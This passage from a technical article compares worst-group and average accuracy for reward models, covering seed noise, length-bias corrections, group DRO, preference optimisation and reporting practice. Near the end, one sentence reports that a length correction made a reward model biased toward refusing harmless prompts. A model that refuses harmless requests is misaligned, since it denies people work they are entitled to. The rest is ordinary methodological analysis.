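On the Amazon reviews, ranking by the lowest group accuracy was no better than ordering the models at random. Ranking by the discounted gain over the worst 10 percentiles beat it on all three datasets. Ranking by the 10th percentile beat it on two but was slightly worse on IMDB. Each column comes from a single set of 16 models, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

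Ties were another problem. Liu, Zhang and colleagues report that 37.5% of the models had identical worst-group accuracies. Accuracy on one reviewer's 75 reviews can take only 76 values, so ties are common. The three reward models with 41.9% on Precise Instruction Following are tied for the same reason.

These results apply only partly to reward models. The review data had more than 500 validation reviewers, all different from the test reviewers, so the worst validation group could not reappear in the test. A reward model benchmark has a handful of fixed domains or a few dozen subsets, and the same ones appear in both halves of a split. With RewardBench's 23 subsets or RM-Bench's 15 topic-and-style cells, it is probably better to select models by the average of their lowest few scores than by the lowest alone. With the five usable domains of RewardBench 2, the worst domain is already known,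 and collecting more items for it would improve the choice of model more than smoothing would.

### Training seeds

A paired test on items can show that one trained reward model is better than another, but not that its training method is better, because retraining with a different random seed gives a different model. The seed sets the order of the training data and the starting values of any new parameters.

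Malik and colleagues provide a little evidence for reward models. Their list of 17 models includes two pairs with identical settings, with averages of 60.0% and 59.1% in one pair and 72.9% and 71.9% in the other. They don't explain the differences, but they mention training with several seeds, so different seeds are a likely cause. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, since another table of the same 17 models gives averages that differ from these by up to 0.6 points.

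A single domain's accuracy probably varies more than the average over the six domains. If the changes in the domains were independent, a one-point change in the average would correspond to a typical change of about $\sqrt6\approx2.4$ points in each domain. This is a rough guess from two pairs, but it is similar in size to many reported differences between training methods. Five runs per method would cut the seed noise in the difference from 2.4 to about 1.1 points, but would not remove the sampling error from the 160 items, which all the runs share.

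With several seeds, a worst-group score can be either the lowest of the group averages or the average of each run's lowest group accuracy. Suppose a method gets 60% on code and 70% on chat with one seed, and 70% on code and 60% on chat with another. Both groups average 65%, so the lowest average is 65%. But each model has a worst-group accuracy of 60%, and a developer will deploy only one of them. Taking the minimum within each run and then averaging, as Brodkey and colleagues do with the maximum, gives the figure that applies to a single model. The lowest average hides weaknesses that move from group to group between runs.

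Reporting only the best seed is a different kind of error from reporting a lucky test score. If seeds really produce models of different quality, the best of five may well be a better model, and a developer has good reason to use it. But its score overstates what someone else would get from running the same recipe once. With a standard deviation of 1.7 points between seeds, which matches the 2.4-point guess above, the best of five would be about two points above the typical run.

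## The trade-off between worst-group and average accuracy

Changing a reward model to improve its worst group often lowers its average accuracy. Some of these apparent trade-offs are only sampling noise, as with the training checkpoints above. The trade-off is real when the reward model relies on a shortcut, such as "longer is better", that is right on most test pairs.

### Why removing a shortcut costs accuracy

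Suppose the chosen answer is the longer one in a share $s$ of the pairs. A reward model that gives credit for length wins extra pairs in this group and loses extra pairs in the other. If a developer removes the credit, accuracy falls by some loss $\ell$ where the chosen answer is longer and rises by some gain $r$ where the rejected answer is longer. The average changes by

$$(1-s)\,r-s\,\ell$$

which is positive only if $s<r/(r+\ell)$. When the chosen answer is longer in 58% of pairs, each point lost on those pairs has to bring at least 1.38 points on the others, or the average falls.

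Suppose a length-biased model scores 80% where the chosen answer is longer and 50% where it is shorter, while a corrected model scores 68% and 62%. The corrected model's worst-group accuracy is 12 points higher, but the length-biased model has the higher average accuracy if the chosen answer is longer in more than half of the test pairs.

| Share of pairs with a longer chosen answer | Length-biased model, average (%) | Corrected model, average (%) |
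|---|---|---|
| 58% | 67.4 | 65.5 |
| 50% | 65.0 | 65.0 |
| 42% | 62.6 | 64.5 |

The models are the same in all three rows, but an evaluator will conclude that the correction lowered accuracy by two points if the test set has the 58:42 mix, and that it raised accuracy by two points if the test set has the opposite mix.

### Length corrections on human preference data

The 58:42 mix comes from a test by Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*. They trained reward models on 30,000 pairs of Anthropic's HH preference data and tested them on about 5,000 others. The chosen answer was longer in 58% of the test pairs. They compared an ordinary reward model with three corrections for length bias. A length penalty subtracts a fixed multiple of the answer's length from its score. ODIN, an earlier method, trains separate outputs for quality and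 length. Their own method, FiMi-RM, works in three stages.

1. They train an ordinary reward model, length bias included.
2. They train a small network to predict that model's score from the answer's length alone.
3. They continue training the reward model on the preference pairs, with an added penalty on the correlation between its scores and the small network's predictions. The two models take turns, eight steps each.

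The small network can learn a curved relationship between length and score, whereas the other two corrections assume a straight line. In the data, the score rose steeply with length up to about 100 tokens and then levelled off, so a fixed penalty per token would lower the scores of long answers too much.

| Reward model | Qwen2.5 7B: all pairs (%) | Chosen longer (%) | Rejected longer (%) | Gemma 2 9B: all pairs (%) | Chosen longer (%) | Rejected longer (%) |
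|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.1 | 80.7 | 56.9 | 66.4 | 80.9 | 47.6 |
| Length penalty | 70.5 | 79.8 | 59.0 | 67.3 | 79.4 | 51.8 |
| ODIN | 70.1 | 78.6 | 59.5 | 67.8 | 76.8 | 56.7 |
| FiMi-RM | 69.8 | 73.6 | 65.7 | 67.3 | 69.1 | 66.4 |

(The overall figures are about half a point below the 58:42 weighted means. Pairs of equal length, which belong to neither subset, are the likely reason.)

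On both base models, FiMi-RM lowers accuracy on pairs where the chosen answer is longer and raises it on pairs where the rejected answer is longer. On Qwen it loses 7.1 points on the first group and gains 8.8 on the second, so average accuracy improves only if fewer than 55% of pairs have a longer chosen answer. On Gemma it loses 11.8 and gains 18.8, which puts the threshold at 61%. In the test set, 58% of pairs have a longer chosen answer, so overall accuracy fell slightly on Qwen and rose on Gemma. The 0.4-point fall on Qwen is too small to distinguish from chance without a paired comparison, while the gains on the second, smaller group are far outside its margin of error of about two points.

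Zhao and colleagues argue that the drop in accuracy doesn't mean the reward model has become worse at judging answers. Like the word counter described earlier, a biased model earns part of its score on the "chosen longer" pairs from length alone. Their stronger evidence comes from having each reward model pick the best of eight answers, then having GPT-4 compare the picks with a common baseline model's answers. On Qwen, FiMi-RM's picks won 76.4% of comparisons, against 73.8% for the ordinary reward model's, although they were shorter on average (125 tokens against 148). After a statistical correction for GPT-4's bias toward long answers, the figures were 72.6% and 68.3%. Gemma showed the same pattern.

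A reward model may be right to give some credit for length, because people often prefer detailed answers, which tend to be long, and some prompts ask for detail. In that case, a correction that removes all correlation between reward and length also removes some information about quality, and part of the drop in majority-group accuracy is a real loss.

### Corrections applied after training

Corrections that don't retrain the reward model involve the same trade-off, because they change only how it uses length. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) compares three such corrections on two public reward models, GRM (a small model built on Gemma 2) and FsfairX (built on Llama 3).

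The length penalty subtracts 0.001 points per character. Locally weighted regression (LWR) uses answers of similar length to estimate how the score depends on length, then subtracts that estimate. The paper's own method, CIRM, finds the neurons whose activity correlates most strongly with five surface features (length, number of paragraphs, word overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text) and fixes them at their median values. CIRM was tuned on 500 RewardBench pairs and tested on the rest.

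| Reward model | RewardBench: chosen longer (%) | Rejected longer (%) | All pairs (%) | RM-Bench: Easy (%) | Hard (%) | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM | 89.9 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 86.7 | 45.7 | 68.0 |
| GRM, length penalty | 88.1 | 91.0 | 89.1 | 84.0 | 51.3 | 68.9 |
| GRM, LWR | 90.6 | 88.4 | 88.7 | 69.5 | 67.0 | 68.9 |
| GRM, CIRM | 90.2 | 89.4 | 89.1 | 86.2 | 47.6 | 68.6 |
| FsfairX | 95.1 | 77.9 | 86.7 | 88.4 | 49.8 | 71.3 |
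| FsfairX, length penalty | 93.5 | 85.1 | 89.7 | 82.4 | 59.6 | 73.0 |
| FsfairX, LWR | 93.5 | 86.0 | 90.1 | 59.6 | 80.1 | 71.3 |
| FsfairX, CIRM | 95.3 | 78.0 | 86.8 | 89.0 | 49.0 | 71.2 |

On RewardBench, the length penalty lowered FsfairX's score by 1.7 points where the chosen answer was longer and raised it by 7.2 points where the chosen answer was shorter. GRM's score fell by 1.8 points in the first group and rose by 1.7 in the second, yet its overall score rose slightly.

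The mix of pairs in the test set explains that rise. The published percentages are consistent with subsets of 885 pairs with a longer chosen answer and 1,210 with a longer rejected answer. The rejected answer is therefore longer in about 58% of the RewardBench pairs that differ in length, whereas in the HH data the chosen answer is more often longer. On RewardBench's mix, the penalty raises GRM's average over these pairs by 0.2 points. On the HH mix, the same accuracy changes on the two subsets would lower it by about 0.35 points.

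LWR had the largest effect on RM-Bench. FsfairX lost 29 points on Easy pairs and gained 30 on Hard pairs, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, and its overall score hardly changed. The lowest of its three style scores rose from 49.8% to 59.6%, but Easy became the worst group because LWR overcorrected, turning a preference for elaborate answers into a preference against them. On GRM, LWR brought Easy and Hard accuracy to within three points of each other and raised the overall score by about a point.

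Shinoda and colleagues present CIRM as a method that avoids the trade-off. Its scores hold steady, but partly because it changes so little. On RewardBench's 1,210 pairs with a longer rejected answer, each reward model gets only one more pair right with CIRM. On pairs where the rejected answer has more paragraphs, CIRM scored lower than no correction, by 1.1 points for GRM and 0.7 for FsfairX. It raised GRM's Hard score by 1.9 points but lowered FsfairX's by 0.8. Shinoda and colleagues suggest that the tuning is responsible, since it selected about 21,500 neurons in GRM and only 1,900 in FsfairX.

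The trade-off also appeared in language models trained on the corrected scores. Shinoda and colleagues had each reward model label pairs of answers, then trained Llama 3 8B on the labels. The model trained on GRM's uncorrected labels won 47.5% of comparisons against a GPT-4 model, or 37.5% after correcting for length. Adding the length penalty to GRM lowered the raw win rate to 40.2% but raised the length-corrected one to 44.5%. CIRM's labels gave 50.1% and 41.9%, both higher than with GRM's uncorrected labels. This is better than CIRM's benchmark scores would suggest, although it rests on one language model's judgments.

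Training a reward model to remove a bias can also create the opposite bias. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school maths questions with three answers each: a concise correct answer, a wrong answer of similar length, and a correct answer padded to about 480 words. A model without a length bias should score each correct answer above the wrong one equally often. An older reward model favoured long answers, scoring the padded answer above the wrong one far more often than the concise answer. Several of the best recent models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove that bias, were less accurate on the padded answer than on the concise one. For these models, the worst group by length may be the pairs where the chosen answer is longer. A tester who checks only the pairs on which older models failed would miss that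 group.

### Training for the worst group

Group DRO puts the worst group directly into the training objective. Sagawa and colleagues keep a weight $q_g$ for each group. At each step, the algorithm draws an example from one group, raises that group's weight according to the example's loss $\ell_g$, rescales all the weights to add up to 1, and updates the model's parameters $\theta$ in proportion to the weight:

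$$q_g\leftarrow q_g\,e^{\eta_q\ell_g},\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta_\theta\,q_g\nabla\ell_g$$

Groups with high losses gain influence until the model improves on them.

With standard settings, the method did little on two of the three datasets. The networks were large enough to fit the training data perfectly, so the training loss was close to zero in every group and the group weights had nothing to correct. The method worked once a strong penalty on large parameters or early stopping kept the networks from fitting perfectly. The table gives average and worst-group test accuracy for the best settings of each method. Upweighting means sampling every group equally often.

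| Dataset | Ordinary training (average / worst, %) | Upweighting (average / worst, %) | Group DRO (average / worst, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird photographs | 97.0 / 63.7 | 95.1 / 88.0 | 93.5 / 91.4 |
| Celebrity faces | 94.9 / 47.8 | 92.9 / 83.3 | 92.9 / 88.9 |
| Sentence pairs | 82.8 / 66.4 | 81.2 / 64.8 | 81.4 / 77.7 |

Group DRO lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points and raised worst-group accuracy by 11 to 41 points. On the sentence pairs, upweighting lowered both.

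In each dataset, the smallest group makes up about 1% of the training examples. If its share of the test set is similar, a 30-point gain there adds 0.3 points to the average, and a slight loss on the large groups cancels it. A length split is more balanced, with 42% of pairs in the smaller group. A gain there affects the average almost as much as an equal loss on the larger group, so a worst-group gain on length can leave the average unchanged or even raise it.

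Sagawa and colleagues also found that small groups did much worse on test data than on training data, so they added a term $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size in training and $C$ is a constant. With $C=2$, the term adds 0.27 to the loss of the group of 56 photographs of waterbirds on land, and would add 0.04 for a group of 3,000. On the birds, worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5% and the average fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On the faces, worst-group accuracy rose by 1.1 points and the average fell by 0.1. At $C=4$ the adjustment was too strong, and the small groups improved at the expense of the large ones.

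Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to preference data in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*. Their method, GRPO, builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The language model then acts as an implicit reward model, scoring each answer by the change in that answer's log-probability during training. GRPO minimises the highest group loss, using weights much like those of group DRO.

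In the main experiment, the groups were survey respondents from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with 309 to 712 questions per country. The chosen answer was the most popular option in that country, and the rejected answer was another option drawn at random. Over five runs with the language model Gemma 2B, GRPO had a lower worst-group loss and a higher worst-group accuracy on average than the same training without group weights.

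GRPO adds the group to the prompt, so the model can score the same answer differently for respondents from Nigeria and from Japan. The ceiling of $1-d/2$ derived earlier, on accuracy for the worse-served of two disagreeing groups, applies only to a model that gives each answer one score. A reward model that doesn't know who is asking will not benefit as much from this kind of training. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that optimising for the worst group may be too conservative and lower average performance. They propose a parameter that blends the two objectives, but leave open how to set it. They also say the method has no significant advantage when the groups are equally large and equally difficult.

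*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty et al., 2024) keeps explicit reward models. According to Ramesh and colleagues, it learns a separate reward function for each sub-population, then trains one language model to be robust across all of them.

Zheng, Shen and colleagues (2023) do without named groups in *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning*. They train a classifier to split the language model's answers into two groups whose average rewards differ as much as possible, and penalise that difference while training the language model. GPT-4 preferred the resulting model's answers to those of standard RLHF in 34.1% of comparisons on summaries and preferred the standard ones in 17.7%, with ties in the rest. On harmful prompts, the figures were 40.4% and 25.9%. These win rates don't show whether the weaker group improved, or by how much.

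A penalty on differences can also reward making the better group worse. With two equally large groups whose average rewards are $R_1>R_2$, an objective of this type is

$$J=\frac{R_1+R_2}{2}-\beta\,\frac{(R_1-R_2)^2}{4}\qquad\Rightarrow\qquad\frac{\partial J}{\partial R_1}=\frac{1-\beta\,(R_1-R_2)}{2}$$

Once the gap exceeds $1/\beta$, lowering $R_1$ improves the objective. Lowering a better group's performance never improves the group DRO objective, because it doesn't reduce the highest loss. But the objective doesn't penalize the decline either, as long as that group still does better than the worst one.

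*TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) lets the group proportions differ from those in the training data by a total shift of at most $\rho$. With $\rho=0$ the objective weights the groups as the training data does, and a large enough $\rho$ gives group DRO. In the example with the 58:42 mix, $\rho=0.1$ allows a mix of 48:52. On that mix, the length-biased model averages 64.4% and the corrected model 64.9%, so a modest shift is enough to favour the corrected model. TPO also allows for shifts in the prompts and preference labels within each group. Jian and Yang report that it matches or beats earlier robust versions of DPO. The error bound on the learned parameters shrinks with the fourth root of the smallest group's size, so halving the bound takes about 16 times as much data from that group.

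### Reporting the whole curve

A method that raises worst-group accuracy and lowers the average may be better than the old one, or it may only have chosen a different compromise that the old model could also have reached. Seo and Han (2024), in *Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling*, separate the two cases for classifiers. They multiply a trained classifier's score for each class by a constant before picking the highest. Each set of constants $c$ gives a different average accuracy $A_c$ and worst-group accuracy $W_c$, so one trained model yields a whole curve without further training. They summarise the curve by its robust coverage:

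$$\text{coverage}=\int_0^1 \max_{c\,:\,A_c\ge t} W_c\;dt$$

For each minimum average accuracy $t$, this metric takes the best worst-group accuracy achievable, then averages these values over $t$. The table gives the results on the celebrity faces. JTT trains a second model with extra weight on the examples the first model got wrong.

| Training method | Worst group, unscaled (%) | Worst group, scaled (%) | Robust coverage (%) |
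|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 34.5 | 82.8 | 83.0 |
| JTT | 75.1 | 82.9 | 77.3 |
| Group DRO | 88.4 | 89.7 | 87.3 |

Before scaling, JTT's worst-group accuracy is 40 points higher than that of ordinary training. After scaling, the two are level and JTT has lower coverage, so most of its apparent gain came from a different compromise between worst-group and average accuracy. Group DRO has a better trade-off curve, but on satellite images its coverage was lower than that of ordinary training (30.8% against 32.9%). Choosing the scaling constants requires validation data with group labels. With 1% of the validation set, the ordinary model's scaled worst-group accuracy still averaged 79.2%, but it varied by about 10 points between runs.

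Multiplying all of a reward model's scores by a constant never changes which answer wins, so a reward model needs a different dial. For length bias, a variable penalty will do:

$$R_\lambda(x,y)=R(x,y)-\lambda\cdot\text{length}(y)$$

A tester who has saved the scores and the lengths can compute the accuracies for any $\lambda$ in seconds.

The next table uses made-up numbers. Suppose that, without any length credit, the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's score is normally distributed with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1. Length adds $b$ to this gap when the chosen answer is longer and subtracts $b$ when it is shorter. Accuracy is then $\Phi(0.5+b)$ on the first group of pairs and $\Phi(0.5-b)$ on the second. Raising the penalty lowers $b$.

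| Length credit $b$ | Chosen longer (%) | Rejected longer (%) | Average, 58:42 mix (%) | Average, even mix (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 90.3 | 38.2 | 68.4 | 64.3 |
| 0.50 | 84.1 | 50.0 | 69.8 | 67.1 |
| 0.32 | 79.4 | 57.1 | 70.0 | 68.3 |
| 0.15 | 74.2 | 63.7 | 69.8 | 68.9 |
| 0 | 69.1 | 69.1 | 69.1 | 69.1 |
| −0.20 | 61.8 | 75.8 | 67.7 | 68.8 |

On the 58:42 mix, average accuracy peaks at a length credit of $b=\ln(0.58/0.42)/(2\times0.5)\approx0.32$. If a model's length credit is higher than that, lowering it to 0.32 improves both worst-group and average accuracy. The trade-off exists only between 0.32 and 0, where lowering $b$ raises worst-group accuracy by 12 points in total and reduces average accuracy by 0.9. Below 0, the correction overshoots and both fall. On an even mix there is no trade-off, because length doesn't help predict which answer is better.

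Zhao and colleagues' ordinary Qwen model scored 80.7% and 56.9% on the two groups. These scores are very close to the row for 0.32, where any further correction lowers average accuracy. Their ordinary Gemma model relied more heavily on length, and all three corrections improved both of its figures.

Robust coverage would be a poor summary of this curve. About 99% of the area comes from required averages below 69.1%, which the model without length credit already meets, so the part of the curve where the trade-off occurs would have almost no effect on the number. A plot of worst-group accuracy against average accuracy, or a table like the one above, is more useful for reward models, whose averages often differ by only a point or two.

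### Which figure to report

Worst-group accuracy is worth reporting because nobody knows what mix of groups a reward model will meet in use. The HH test and RewardBench have almost opposite length mixes, so a developer who relied on average accuracy could accept a length penalty for GRM on one and reject it on the other. Training against a reward model also changes the mix, because the language model learns to produce whatever the reward model overrates. When Shinoda and colleagues trained Gemma 2 9B on labels from GRM and FsfairX, its answers on a standard set of prompts grew by 18% and 28% respectively. As answers grow longer, the reward model has to compare good answers with long bad ones more often than in the human preference data.

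The average is worth reporting because a reward model can have a better worst-group score without being a better model. Random guessing scores 50% on every group, which is higher than the ordinary Gemma model's 47.6% on its worst group, but the Gemma model is still preferable. A worst-group score also doesn't show losses in other groups. LWR raised FsfairX's lowest style score on RM-Bench by ten points but lowered accuracy by 29 points on the group where the model had been strongest. A language model trained on the adjusted reward model's scores would learn to avoid detail even where the detailed answer is right.

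Reporting accuracy for every group settles part of this dispute. If one model is at least as accurate as another on every group, it is at least as accurate on any mix of them, and both sides agree. For example, INF, a 70-billion-parameter reward model in the same study, beats the uncorrected FsfairX on Easy, Normal and Hard pairs. When each model is better on some groups, the reader can calculate the mix at which the preference flips. INF is 10.4 points better than FsfairX with the length penalty on Easy pairs and 7.2 points worse on Hard ones. In a mix of only Easy and Hard pairs, the corrected FsfairX therefore has the higher average accuracy when fewer than 41% of the pairs are Easy. A table of group accuracies also shows levelling down, because readers can see whether accuracy fell on the better group as it rose on the worse one.

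The table has to include groups that the correction did not target. When Wang and colleagues reduced their reward model's length bias, they introduced a bias toward refusing harmless prompts, which a table split only by length would have missed.

A developer can't decide from group accuracies alone which mix of groups to plan for, or whether a longer answer deserves some credit. The developer can estimate the mix by sampling real prompts and the language model's own answers to them, and repeating this as training changes those answers. Whether length deserves credit depends on what users want, so the developer needs human comparisons in which the longer answer adds nothing but words.
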